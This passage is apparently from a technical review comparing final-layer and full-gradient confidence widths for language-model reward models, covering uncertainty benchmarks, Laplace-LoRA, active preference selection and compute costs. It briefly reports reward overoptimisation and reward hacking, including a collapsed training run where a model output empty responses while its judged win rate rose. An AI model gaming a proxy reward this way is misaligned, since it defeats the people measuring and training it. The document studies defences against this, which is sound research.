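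To calculate F, they assume random weights, nearly orthogonal inputs, and labels that are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. With these labels, F depends on the kernel only through its eigenvalues. Random matrix theory gives the distribution of those eigenvalues when the number of examples and the layer widths grow in proportion, so F/n converges to a limit that the researchers can compute for both kernels.

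The limit cannot fall below (1 + log 2π)/2, or about 1.42, which is the entropy of the labels. When the layers are much wider than the number of examples, both kernels reach this value with the right λ. K is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the prior treats the examples as unrelated, which is the correct model of pure noise.

The kernels differ when examples far outnumber the units in a layer. The final-layer kernel has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are final-layer features, so it cannot account for independent labels on that many examples. With τ = 0.01, its free energy per example approaches 48.6, and it grows without limit as τ goes to zero. The gradient kernel still reaches 1.42 with a suitable λ, because it has far more features. Real models often have many more examples than final-layer features. Wilson and colleagues point out that ResNet-50, a standard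 image network, has 2,048 final-layer features and 1.28 million training images on ImageNet, or about 626 images per feature. A reward model with 4,096 features and a million comparisons would have about 244 comparisons per feature.

They argue that this disadvantage disappears with training, because when they recomputed the free energy on trained networks, the final-layer value was lower than the gradient value. This reversal is weak evidence because, after training, they centre the prior on the network's own predictions, so the residuals that replace y are almost zero and only the determinant is left. The gradient kernel is the final-layer kernel plus a non-negative term, so for the same λ and τ its determinant is at least as large. The final layer then has the lower free energy because its prior is narrower, and a kernel of zero, which would mean no uncertainty anywhere, would have a lower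 free energy still.

The theory also does not cover test inputs. It shows that the two priors can account for random labels about equally well in very wide networks, but it does not show that the two confidence widths rank new inputs similarly. The case for the final layer therefore rests mostly on the experiments.

### How the experiments computed both uncertainties

The bandit studies compared a full final-layer matrix with a diagonal gradient matrix. Wilson and colleagues avoid storing either matrix by sampling:

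1. Replace the trained network by its first-order expansion, either in the head weights alone or in all the weights.
2. Start from a random point near the trained weights.
3. Run gradient descent until the expansion fits the training data again. For classification, the targets are the trained network's own outputs.
4. Repeat with new starting points, and use the spread of the resulting predictions as the uncertainty.

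Gradient descent corrects the initial weights only in directions that affect the training outputs. The randomness in other directions remains, so networks with different initial weights disagree on new inputs.

When run to convergence, this procedure treats the labels as noise-free, so it leaves no uncertainty in any direction the training data cover, however weakly. The final layer often has fewer weights than there are training outputs, so its exact uncertainty could be zero for every input. In practice, many final-layer directions hardly vary over the training data, and gradient descent that stops after a few passes leaves the weights along them almost as random as they started. A direction with eigenvalue s in the data matrix keeps a share (1 − as)²ᵏ of its variance after k steps with learning rate a. Ridge regression with penalty λ would leave λ/(λ + s), so stopping early has a similar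 effect to the ridge penalty.

The two methods did not always use the same learning rate, number of passes or spread of starting points. In seven of the eight image experiments, the starting spread for the final layer was 10 to 100 times larger. Separate settings are reasonable for comparing each method at its best, but the guarantee of a larger gradient width no longer applies when the settings differ.

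### What Wilson and colleagues found

The regression tests used nine UCI datasets and small networks, with the overall scale of the uncertainty tuned on validation data to minimise calibration error. The final-layer method had the lower average negative log-likelihood on seven of the nine datasets. Most of the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs, and some reflect better predictions as well as better uncertainty estimates. Calibration errors were at most 0.012 for both methods, as expected given that the tuning minimised them.

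The image experiments used three kinds of network and six datasets, in eight combinations. They measured how well the uncertainty separated correct predictions from errors and from predictions on unfamiliar images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, for example, the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes. The two uncertainty scores were the variance of the predicted class's probability and the mutual information, which measures how much the sampled predictions disagree. The table gives AUROCs for the six larger networks, with an ensemble for comparison.

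| Network and training data | Errors, variance: final layer | Full gradient | Unfamiliar, variance: final layer | Full gradient | Unfamiliar, mutual information: final layer | Full gradient | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, MNIST | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.994 |
| ResNet-9, FashionMNIST | 0.919 | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.919 |
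| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.826 | 0.770 | 0.838 | 0.792 | 0.878 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| ResNet-50, SVHN | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.904 | 0.922 | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.957 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.811 | 0.813 | 0.773 | 0.796 | 0.918 | 0.895 | – |

Most of the gaps are small, and Wilson and colleagues read them as a tie. Averaged over all eight combinations, though, the final layer was about 1% better at detecting errors, and the full gradient was 1 to 2% better at detecting unfamiliar images. Judged by variance, the full gradient led on unfamiliar images in six of the eight, though its lead on CIFAR-10 was only 0.0002. The largest of these leads were on the two small LeNet networks, not shown in the table (0.961 against 0.928 and 0.946 against 0.887). The results include no measure of variation between runs, so some of these differences could be chance.

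The ensemble was the best of the three methods at detecting unfamiliar images in all five rows that include an ensemble. Since separately trained networks learn different features, this gives some reason to doubt Wilson and colleagues' suggestion that uncertainty arises from how a network uses its features and not from the features themselves.

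## Evidence from language-model reward estimates

No published study appears to directly compare final-layer and full-gradient confidence widths on a language-model reward model. The closest studies compare whole methods, which differ in how they train the features as well as in where they measure the uncertainty.

### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ* compared four ways of adding uncertainty to a reward model:

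| Method | What trains on the preferences | Where the uncertainty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | The head | The final-layer width |
| Ensemble of small heads | 20 heads, each a two-layer network with 128 units per layer | The spread of the 20 scores |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters of rank 16, each with its own linear head | The spread of the 8 scores |
| Dropout | The whole language model, through DPO | The spread of 20 scores, each with random entries of the final embedding set to zero |

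The first two methods leave the language model frozen and the other two adapt it. The ensembles need an extra term in the training loss that pulls each head's scores towards zero, because comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the reward. Without it, two heads could predict the same reward gaps and still differ by a constant of 10, which would give every response a standard deviation of about 7.

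The researchers used two families of base models. The Qwen3 models are general-purpose language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers trained each method on one of three preference datasets, UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) or Tulu 3 (273,000), and tested it on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. They ran the LoRA ensemble and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because these methods needed more computation.

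### How the ranking score works

A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and let CT and CF be the numbers of confident ones among them. The ranking score is

CT/(T + αF) − CF/(F + αT), with α = 0.2.

With α = 0, the score is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident, regardless of accuracy. With α = 1, confident successes and confident errors count equally, and a model with no uncertainty scores twice its accuracy minus 1. The researchers chose 0.2 as a compromise. At that setting, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% increases the weight on confidence among correct predictions from 0.88 to 0.95 and reduces the weight on confidence among wrong ones from 0.77 to 0.56.

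Accuracy therefore still has a large effect. Consider three hypothetical models tested on 1,000 comparisons:

| Model | Correct | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative intervals | 800 | 480 | 40 | 0.46 |
| Same scores, intervals of zero width | 800 | 800 | 200 | 0.40 |
| More accurate, intervals of zero width | 900 | 900 | 100 | 0.62 |

The third model ranks first even though it has no uncertainty estimate, so a higher ranking score can come from better features, better intervals or both.

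The score also depends on β, since a larger β makes more intervals overlap. The researchers used β = 2 for the small heads and dropout but 0.5 for the linear head. Different values are reasonable because the methods measure uncertainty on different scales, but other values could have changed the ranking.

The methods differed little in calibration. The expected calibration error was mostly below 0.10, and the error in the bounds was mostly below 0.04. The second measure only counts cases where the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so very wide bounds would have zero error. The clearest failure was the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, where the error in the bounds rose sharply. The researchers attribute this to overfitting.

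### Better features or better uncertainty?

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model made a large difference. Both methods with a frozen language model did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout when they started from the generic Qwen3. They did much better when they started from Skywork-Reward-V2, with more correct predictions and more confident correct ones.

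This fits the representation bias in the Neural-LinUCB theorem, because a generic language model's final embedding may not encode what annotators care about in a form a linear head can use.

The dropout result is evidence against measuring uncertainty below the head. The dropout method adapts the whole language model but adds randomness only at the final embedding, and it still beat the frozen methods when all of them started from a generic model. Like the LoRA ensemble, it uses adapted features, which would raise the ranking score by improving accuracy, even if the uncertainty estimates were no better.

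A fairer test of the final-layer width would first adapt the language model to preferences and then fit a Bayesian linear head to its embeddings. The Skywork-Reward-V2 runs are close to this test, and the linear head performed well in them. But those models had been trained on over 400 times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains, so there was probably little uncertainty left about their features. A developer who adapts a generic model on 62,000 comparisons would have more uncertainty about its features.

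*RewardUQ* did not test a gradient ellipsoid, so it cannot show whether one would have covered the frozen methods' errors. It also left out policy training against the reward models, where the methods could differ more than they do on RewardBench's ready-made responses.

### Gradient widths for LoRA adapters

In an earlier study, *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) used gradient features on a reward model, but only for the adapter weights. They applied Laplace-LoRA, which some of them had developed for language models in general. They trained the reward model with LoRA and then fitted a Gaussian to the adapter weights. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) gives the Gaussian's covariance as (F + λI)⁻¹, where F approximates the Hessian, so the linearised Laplace formula becomes √(gᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹g), where g is the derivative of the score with respect to the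 adapter weights alone. This is the gradient width with all the frozen weights treated as known. Preference training never changed those weights, so the data could not have changed the uncertainty about them.

It helps to see what these gradients contain. LoRA replaces a layer's output W₀a with W₀a + BAa, where a is the input, W₀ is frozen, and A and B are the thin matrices. Let s be the derivative of the score in the layer's output. For a single token and leaving out a constant factor, the derivatives are

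- (Bᵀs)aᵀ for A,
- s(Aa)ᵀ for B.

The derivative for the full matrix would be saᵀ. The gradient for A keeps all of the input a but compresses s to as many numbers as the adapter's rank, while the gradient for B keeps all of s but compresses a to the same number of values. An adapter in a lower layer can therefore still respond to information in the input that the final embedding has lost, as long as Bᵀs is not zero.

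Yang and colleagues describe the Gaussian as covering the LoRA weights. Unless the head also has an adapter, the width then omits uncertainty about the head, which is the only uncertainty a final-layer width includes.

### The Kronecker-factored approximation

Even for adapters alone, the Hessian is too large to use directly. Laplace-LoRA simplifies it in several steps:

1. It replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information, a sum of products of gradients. For a comparison in which the model gives one response a probability p of winning, the contribution is p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ, where Δ is the difference between the two responses' gradients.
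2. It ignores correlations between different weight matrices, which leaves one block for each thin matrix.
3. It splits each block into two smaller matrices. If q is the gradient of the log-likelihood at the matrix's output, the exact block is the average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (qqᵀ) over the data. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. The approximation averages aaᵀ and qqᵀ separately and then takes their product.
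4. It compresses the larger of the two matrices. Adapters have one long side and one short side, so one factor is much bigger than the other, as *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction Analysis* (2025) explains. A truncated singular value decomposition keeps only that factor's most important directions.

For example, a rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 32,768 weights in each thin matrix. The exact block for each thin matrix therefore has about 1.07 billion entries, while its two factors have 16.8 million and 64. The fourth step is needed because the first factor is still large compared with the 32,768 weights it describes.

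The Kronecker-factored form is a much better approximation than a diagonal. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) notes that the diagonal ignores correlations, while the Kronecker form captures those within a layer. The Kronecker form would therefore treat copied inputs to one layer as a single feature, but copies in different layers would still count separately under the second step.

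The third step can also cause errors. Suppose a weight's input a is 2 on half of a hundred examples and 0 on the rest, and the sensitivity q is 2 exactly when a is 0. The product aq is always zero, so the data contain no information about this weight. But a² and q² both average 2, so the approximation adds 4 for each example. With λ = 1, a new response with a gradient of 1 in this weight should have a width of 1, but the approximation gives 0.05. This error arises when a response combines an input and a sensitivity that each appear in the data but never together. A policy that searches for high scores might well produce such combinations.

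Preference data add a further difficulty, because the gradient for a comparison depends on the difference between the reward gradients of the two responses. An implementation that pools the activations of chosen and rejected responses would lose the minus sign, as would one that sums a final-layer matrix over single responses.

After these steps, computing the width for a new response still requires a backward pass through the model. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists this and the factors' memory use as limitations of Laplace-LoRA. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) drops the adapters but keeps the approximations, using the Fisher matrix and its Kronecker factors at a fixed model checkpoint.

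### Best-of-n results with Laplace-LoRA

Yang and colleagues tested the widths with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Overoptimisation appears under this method without any policy training, because a larger n selects more strongly for errors in the score.

A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard. It labelled pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter proxy on those labels with rank-8 adapters, then sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Choosing the best of the 12,500 gives a policy with a KL divergence of about 8.4 from the original.

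Yang and colleagues subtracted either k times the standard deviation or k times the variance from each score, with k from 1 to 10. The gold reward eventually fell as n grew in best-of-n sampling without a penalty, but held up considerably better with one. An ensemble of reward models also clearly beat the single model, and applying Laplace-LoRA to each member of the ensemble improved on that. Yang and colleagues plot these gains as curves but don't tabulate them. They extend the finding to RLHF in their conclusion, although the experiments they describe use best-of-n sampling.

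The two penalties performed about equally for moderate k, though the variance penalty may have done slightly better. At larger k, up to 30, the standard-deviation penalty did more harm. This makes sense if most widths are small, because at a width of 0.1 and k = 30, the standard-deviation penalty subtracts 3 from the score and the variance penalty only 0.3.

There is also a theoretical argument for a variance penalty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a penalty of s²/(2c) for a Gaussian reward estimate with variance s², where c is the coefficient on the KL term in training, so k = 10 corresponds to c = 0.05. This rule leaves no multiplier to tune, so the widths would need the right scale from the start. Two widths that rank responses identically but differ in scale would lead to different policies.

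The best-of-n experiment shows that adapter gradients carry a useful signal. Yang and colleagues compared this signal only with a single model and with ensembles, so the experiment doesn't establish whether it is better than a final-layer width. A final-layer version would have been easy to add because the model is so small.

They do cite some evidence for using layers below the head. They report that a 2024 study by Shun Zhang and others found that LoRA ensembles helped best-of-n sampling about as much as ensembles of full models, while ensembles of last layers helped only a little. But last-layer ensembles can fail because linear heads trained on the same features and data all minimise the same convex loss, so they tend to converge to similar weights and agree even where the data provide little information. This problem does not affect the final-layer width, which does not depend on disagreement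 between heads.

### Thompson sampling with GPT-2

*On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues, 2024) compared last-layer and all-weight uncertainty in one experiment. The reward estimates came from ratings rather than comparisons. In each of 100 rounds, the learner received 32 texts and decided whether to publish each one. The reward was 1 for publishing a harmless text, −0.5 for publishing a toxic one, and 0.5 for not publishing.

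Under these rewards, publishing a text is worthwhile only if its chance of being toxic is below one third. Between 33% and 50% of the texts were toxic, depending on the dataset, so a learner that cannot yet tell toxic texts from harmless ones has little reason to publish. If it stops publishing, it always earns 0.5 and learns nothing more about the texts. On the main dataset, where 36% of comments were toxic, never publishing gives an average regret of 0.32 per comment. Felicioni and colleagues found that the greedy learner sometimes got stuck on the worse action.

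All the learners used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and a new linear layer on its 768 final features, and all of them fine-tuned the whole network after every round. They differed mainly in how they sampled a plausible model before acting:

- Last-layer Laplace sampled only the head's weights, using the full Hessian for the head.
- Diagonal Laplace sampled every weight in the network, using only the diagonal of an approximate Hessian.
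- Dropout left GPT-2's usual dropout switched on.
- The epinet, a small extra network, took the final-layer features and a random vector as inputs, so each random vector gave a different prediction.

Felicioni and colleagues averaged 20 runs per task. The table gives each method's regret relative to greedy choice.

| Task | Toxic share | Last-layer Laplace | Epinet | Diagonal Laplace | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
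| Online comments | 36% | Lowest | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Film reviews (negative counted as toxic) | 50% | Lowest | Lower | Similar | Similar |
| Offensive tweets | 33% | Lowest | Lower | Lower | Similar |
| Hateful tweets | 42% | Lowest | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Last-layer Laplace was also best in a repeat of the hateful-tweets task with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Both methods that beat greedy choice on all four tasks took their uncertainty from the final-layer features.

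Felicioni and colleagues explain the result as a trade-off. Fixing the weights below the head can reduce exploration, but it makes it feasible to compute a full Hessian, which improves the quality of exploration. They suggest that diagonal Laplace did poorly on film reviews because they had tuned every method on the online comments.

Their tuning results support the first explanation. For both Laplace methods they tried prior variances from 0.0001 to 0.01, and when several settings did about equally well, they chose the one with the largest variances. Last-layer Laplace ended up with the largest prior variance in that range and diagonal Laplace with the smallest, even though the tie-breaking rule favoured large ones. Diagonal Laplace presumably explored too much at higher settings, and an even smaller variance might have worked better.

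Diagonal Laplace may have done poorly partly because it ran the network with the sampled weights. At the largest prior variance, this would initially add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of 124 million weights, which would probably ruin the predictions. A gradient width avoids this by using the first-order expansion of the network. Yang and colleagues cite several papers in which predicting with the expansion worked better than sampling weights directly. Diagonal Laplace also used a different penalty on changes to the weights during training, so its reward predictions could differ from those of the other methods as well.

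The experiment is therefore good evidence that a full matrix on the head works better than a diagonal matrix on all the weights, at least for learners that sample weights this way. As in the earlier bandit benchmarks, however, the method that covered all the weights also used the cruder approximation, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of covering more weights.

In a separate test, greedy learners using a transformer of about 7 million parameters trained from scratch always got stuck on the worse actions. Pretrained features mattered a great deal here, as they did in *RewardUQ*.

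### The closest attempts at a direct comparison

Most recent work on reward models uses the head for practical reasons. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) used a last-layer Laplace approximation to decide which pairs annotators should compare. They preferred an exact Hessian for about 512 head weights to a diagonal or Fisher approximation for the whole network, but did not test the alternatives. They built their reward model on Pythia-70M, which Yang and colleagues also used, with adapters. The two studies still cannot replace a direct comparison, because they used different data and only Yang and colleagues used the uncertainty to penalise scores, while Cercola and colleagues used it to collect labels.

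Hahami and colleagues name ensembles and a Bayesian last layer as the two practical options for estimating reward uncertainty, and do not discuss gradient features. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites the Laplace-LoRA reward models as motivation but instead infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations in the prompt. ActiveDPO computes gradient widths on language models, but uses them to choose pairs for labelling.

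Zhang and colleagues compared their final-layer widths with ensembles of full reward models and of LoRA adapters, but not with gradient widths. They list uncertainty estimates from intermediate layers as future work.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) comes closest to comparing the final-layer and full-gradient approaches on one reward model. It derives how large a change in the weights would flip the sign of a response's advantage, both for the head alone and for all the weights. The advantage is the response's reward minus the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error that flips the sign changes the policy in the wrong direction.

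To first order, this distance is the size of the advantage divided by the length of its gradient. Suppose the advantage is 1, the head's part of the gradient has length 3 and the representation's part has length 4. The whole gradient then has length 5, so the distance is 0.33 for the head alone and 0.20 for all the weights. The distance for all the weights can never exceed the head's distance, for the same reason that the gradient width can never be smaller than the final-layer width. The paper's main method uses the head, on the argument that the head's distance also controls the distance for all the weights. But the head is a good substitute only if the lengths of the two parts of the gradient stay roughly in proportion across responses.

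These distances are not confidence widths, because they contain no data matrix and so treat a change in any direction as equally plausible.

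## Whether gradient features are affordable for a large reward model

We calculated the figures in the table for a reward model with 7 billion parameters and a dataset of 62,000 preference pairs, about the size of UltraFeedback. Other estimates in this section without a named source are also our own. Matrices use 32-bit numbers and stored gradients use 16-bit numbers.

| What has to be stored | Size |
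|---|---|
| Final-layer matrix, 4,096 features | 67 MB |
| Full-gradient matrix, 7 billion weights | 200 exabytes |
| Matrix for LoRA weights, 1% of the model | 20 petabytes |
| One full gradient | 14 GB |
| Full gradients for all pairs | 870 TB |
| LoRA gradients for all pairs | 8.7 TB |
| Matrix for gradients projected to 8,192 dimensions | 268 MB |
| Projected gradients for all pairs | 1 GB |

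The full-gradient matrix is too large to store, and LoRA alone doesn't shrink it enough. LoRA makes the gradient 100 times shorter and the matrix 10,000 times smaller, but the matrix would still take 20 petabytes. Keeping only the diagonal of the full matrix would take 28 GB.

Random projection shrinks the problem much further by multiplying every gradient by the same random matrix, here one with 8,192 rows, and computing the widths from the resulting vectors. The usual justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that about log(n)/ε² dimensions are enough to preserve the distances between n fixed vectors to within a factor of 1 ± ε, however many dimensions the original vectors had.

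### The dual form

The exact width also follows from inner products between gradients, without the large matrix. Let Δᵢ be the gradient difference for training pair i, and let K be the 62,000 × 62,000 matrix of inner products ΔᵢᵀΔⱼ. For a new gradient g, let k be the list of its inner products with all the Δᵢ. A standard matrix identity then gives

gᵀZ⁻¹g = (1/λ) · [gᵀg − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k].

The first term is the squared width with no data, and the second is how much the training pairs reduce it. In the earlier example of length and accuracy, the familiar response (1, 1) has a squared width of 2 − 1.92 = 0.08, so its width is 0.28, as before. The response (1, −1) has an inner product of zero with every training example, so nothing is subtracted and its width stays at √2.

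K takes up 15 GB, and a single GPU can invert it in minutes. Computing k is harder because it requires 62,000 inner products for every new response, each between vectors of 7 billion numbers. That is about 120 times as much arithmetic as scoring a 500-token response. It also requires reading 870 TB of stored gradients, which takes a day at 10 GB per second. The gradients can be read once for a whole batch of responses, but policy training produces a new batch at every step. With LoRA gradients, each reading takes about 15 minutes, which is still too slow to repeat at every step.

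There is a way to get exact inner products without building the gradients. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, use the fact that the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over tokens, in which each token contributes the product of its input a and the sensitivity s at the layer's output. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore

Σₜ Σᵤ (aₜᵀa′ᵤ)(sₜᵀs′ᵤ),

where t runs over the tokens of one text and u over those of the other. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and a 500-token text, the factors a and s take a quarter of the space of the full gradient. But the double sum needs about 2 billion multiplications, compared with 17 million for two gradients that are already built. The factors save work when there are few comparisons or short texts, and the dual form needs 62,000 comparisons per response. The software that Liu and colleagues wrote estimates the cost of both routes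 for each layer and picks the cheaper one.

### The cost of a backward pass for every response

A final-layer width needs almost no extra computation during policy training, because the reward model already computes φ to score the response. Zhang and colleagues invert their matrix once beforehand, so each width takes about 17 million multiplications, or 1/200,000 of the computation needed to score a 500-token response.

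Computing a gradient width requires a backward pass through the reward model for every sampled response. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so adding one triples the arithmetic needed for scoring. If the width uses gradients for the LoRA weights alone, the arithmetic only doubles, because gradients for the frozen weights don't have to be computed.

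Computing full gradients for a large reward model is practical because scoring is only one part of policy training. If the policy and the reward model are the same size, each response takes about six forward passes' worth of arithmetic: one to generate it, one for the reference model to compute the KL penalty, one to score it, and about three to update the policy. A full backward pass through the reward model raises the total from six to eight, or by a third. An ensemble of eight LoRA reward models, like the one in *RewardUQ*, would raise it from six to thirteen if each member needs its own forward pass.

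Projection adds further computation. Using a dense random matrix to reduce a LoRA gradient to 8,192 numbers takes about 16% as much arithmetic as the forward pass. For the full gradient, it takes 16 times as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and the matrix would have 57 trillion entries.

The best measurements of these requirements come from data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's output. The standard estimate is gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for training example i, g is the gradient for the output and H approximates the Hessian. This estimate has the same form as a squared confidence width, except that the width has g on both sides. Attribution researchers therefore had to solve the same storage problem, and the 2023 method TRAK does so with random projection.

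A later method, LoGra, projects the two factors of each gradient separately. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, it can shorten a and s to 64 numbers each and sum their products over tokens, which gives 4,096 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This adds about 3% to the arithmetic of the forward pass. *GraSS* (2025) also drops some of the gradient's entries before projecting, and one version compresses gradients up to 165% faster on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

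In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) timed LoGra and their own method, EOGP, on one Nvidia B200 GPU with documents of about 500 tokens. The times include computing the gradient, compressing it and writing it to disk.

| Model size | Uncompressed gradient | Compressed by EOGP | Seconds per example, EOGP | Seconds per example, LoGra |
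|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.1 GB | 29 KB | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 7 billion | 13.0 GB | 58 KB | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 13 billion | 25.4 GB | 72 KB | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 32 billion | 62.4 GB | 116 KB | 0.25 | 0.28 |

At these speeds, the 124,000 responses in 62,000 pairs would take about three and a half hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and eight and a half for the largest. A million responses sampled during policy training would take about 28 GPU-hours at 7 billion parameters. These speeds are for gradients of the language-modelling loss, but a reward model of the same size needs nearly the same computation.

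The 58 KB does not include files that all examples share. EOGP uses a correction matrix of about 1 GB for each weight matrix, or 240 GB in total for the 7-billion-parameter model, while the compressed gradients of 62,000 pairs would take under 4 GB. Heo and colleagues designed the method for very large collections, where the shared files add little storage per example.

### ActiveDPO

ActiveDPO, which Lin and colleagues use to choose pairs for labelling, works in rounds:

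1. Draw 1,000 prompts and generate three responses to each with the current model, which gives 3,000 candidate pairs.
2. Compute the gradient of the implicit reward for every response, with respect to LoRA weights of rank 128.
3. Project each gradient to 8,192 dimensions and scale it to length 1.
4. Pick the pair whose gradient difference has the largest width, add that difference to the data matrix, and repeat until there are 50 pairs.
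5. Have the 50 pairs labelled and train the model on them with DPO.

Updating the matrix after every pick keeps the algorithm from choosing 50 versions of the same pair. It only needs to recompute the gradients once per round. According to Lin and colleagues, the forward and backward passes take most of the time, and the projection is fast by comparison.

The ActiveDPO experiments used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, with one dataset of Reddit summaries and one of long answers to questions. A public reward model replaced the human annotators and also graded the results, so a method could do well partly by fitting that model's quirks.

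ActiveDPO generally reached higher average rewards than the other methods with the same number of labels. One baseline, APLP, selects data partly by the gap between the two estimated rewards. It did well on Gemma but did worse than random selection on Llama-2. In one test, all the methods performed about equally by the last round, and Lin and colleagues say that the choice of data tends to matter less for larger models.

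The most relevant comparison is with APO, which assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features. ActiveDPO beat APO, but it also generated new responses with the improved model in every round, whereas APO, following its original design, kept the old ones. New responses help on their own because the model gets feedback on what it currently writes, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from gradient features.

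Two further experiments tested the shortcuts. Scaling the gradients to length 1 helped on the long answers but made little difference on the summaries, probably because the summaries vary less in length. Projecting to fewer than 8,192 dimensions hurt performance, and projecting to more didn't improve it.

That plateau may not hold for a reward model trained on a large dataset. ActiveDPO's data matrix contains only the labelled pairs, which at 50 per round would outnumber the 8,192 dimensions after 164 rounds. A dataset of 62,000 pairs exceeds the number of dimensions from the start.

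Scaling to length 1 would also be a problem in a penalty, because dividing by the length removes part of the uncertainty and means the result is no longer in units of reward.

### Random selection as a baseline

ActiveDPO's extra computation is worthwhile only if choosing pairs carefully works better than choosing them at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) found little benefit from careful selection when running DPO on fresh responses from four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following data. The selection method it tested first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are most unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.

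With GPT-5-mini as the judge on the harmlessness data, random selection had the higher win rate against the starting model for all three models tested:

| Model | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Active selection preserved slightly more of the models' general ability on standard benchmarks in these runs. But a cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 with random selection. Oh and colleagues think that a pretrained model's own responses are already varied and informative enough that it can learn most of what it needs from a random sample.

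The exception was when training sometimes collapsed. With a weaker reward model as the judge, random selection on Gemma-2B lowered benchmark accuracy by 9.6 percentage points on average, though the result varied enormously between runs. Active selection did not lower accuracy. In one collapsed run, the model eventually returned empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%.

Oh and colleagues tested only this selection method, which uses neither gradients nor a data matrix. It resembles APLP, which also did badly in some of Lin and colleagues' tests. So the finding doesn't contradict ActiveDPO's results, but it does mean others need to replicate them, with random selection as the main baseline.

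Neither study penalises uncertain rewards. A poor confidence width in ActiveDPO only wastes a label, so the method's success at choosing what to label is weak evidence that a penalty would work.

### When training pairs fill the projected space

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma covers distances and inner products, but a confidence width also depends on the inverse of a matrix. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) shows that, without regularisation, projection gives the right answer for all gradients in the span of the training data only if the number of projected dimensions is at least the rank of the data matrix. For large networks, this rank is usually close to the number of training examples.

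Regularisation relaxes the requirement. The number of dimensions then has to exceed the effective dimension, which Hu and colleagues define as

d_λ = Σ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ),

where the μⱼ are the eigenvalues of the data matrix before adding λI. This differs from the formula in NeuralUCB's regret bound but serves the same purpose. For an error of ε, the projection needs on the order of d_λ/ε² dimensions, and for Gaussian projections there are cases where fewer will not do.

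These guarantees cover gradients in the span of the training gradients, but the gradient of a new response usually has a component outside that span. Hu and colleagues call the error from this component leakage and bound it for attribution, where one of the two gradients belongs to a training example. A confidence width instead pairs the new gradient with itself, and the component outside the span is what should make the width large.

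An idealised example shows how badly this can fail. Suppose λ = 1 and every gradient has length 1. A "familiar" response has the same gradient as one of the training pairs, and a "new" response has a gradient at right angles to all of theirs. The table gives the widths that random matrix theory predicts.

| 62,000 training gradients | Dimensions kept | Width, familiar | Width, new |
|---|---|---|---|
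| All unrelated | All | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| All unrelated | 917,504 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| All unrelated | 8,192 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 100 groups of 620 identical ones | All | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 100 groups of 620 identical ones | 8,192 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

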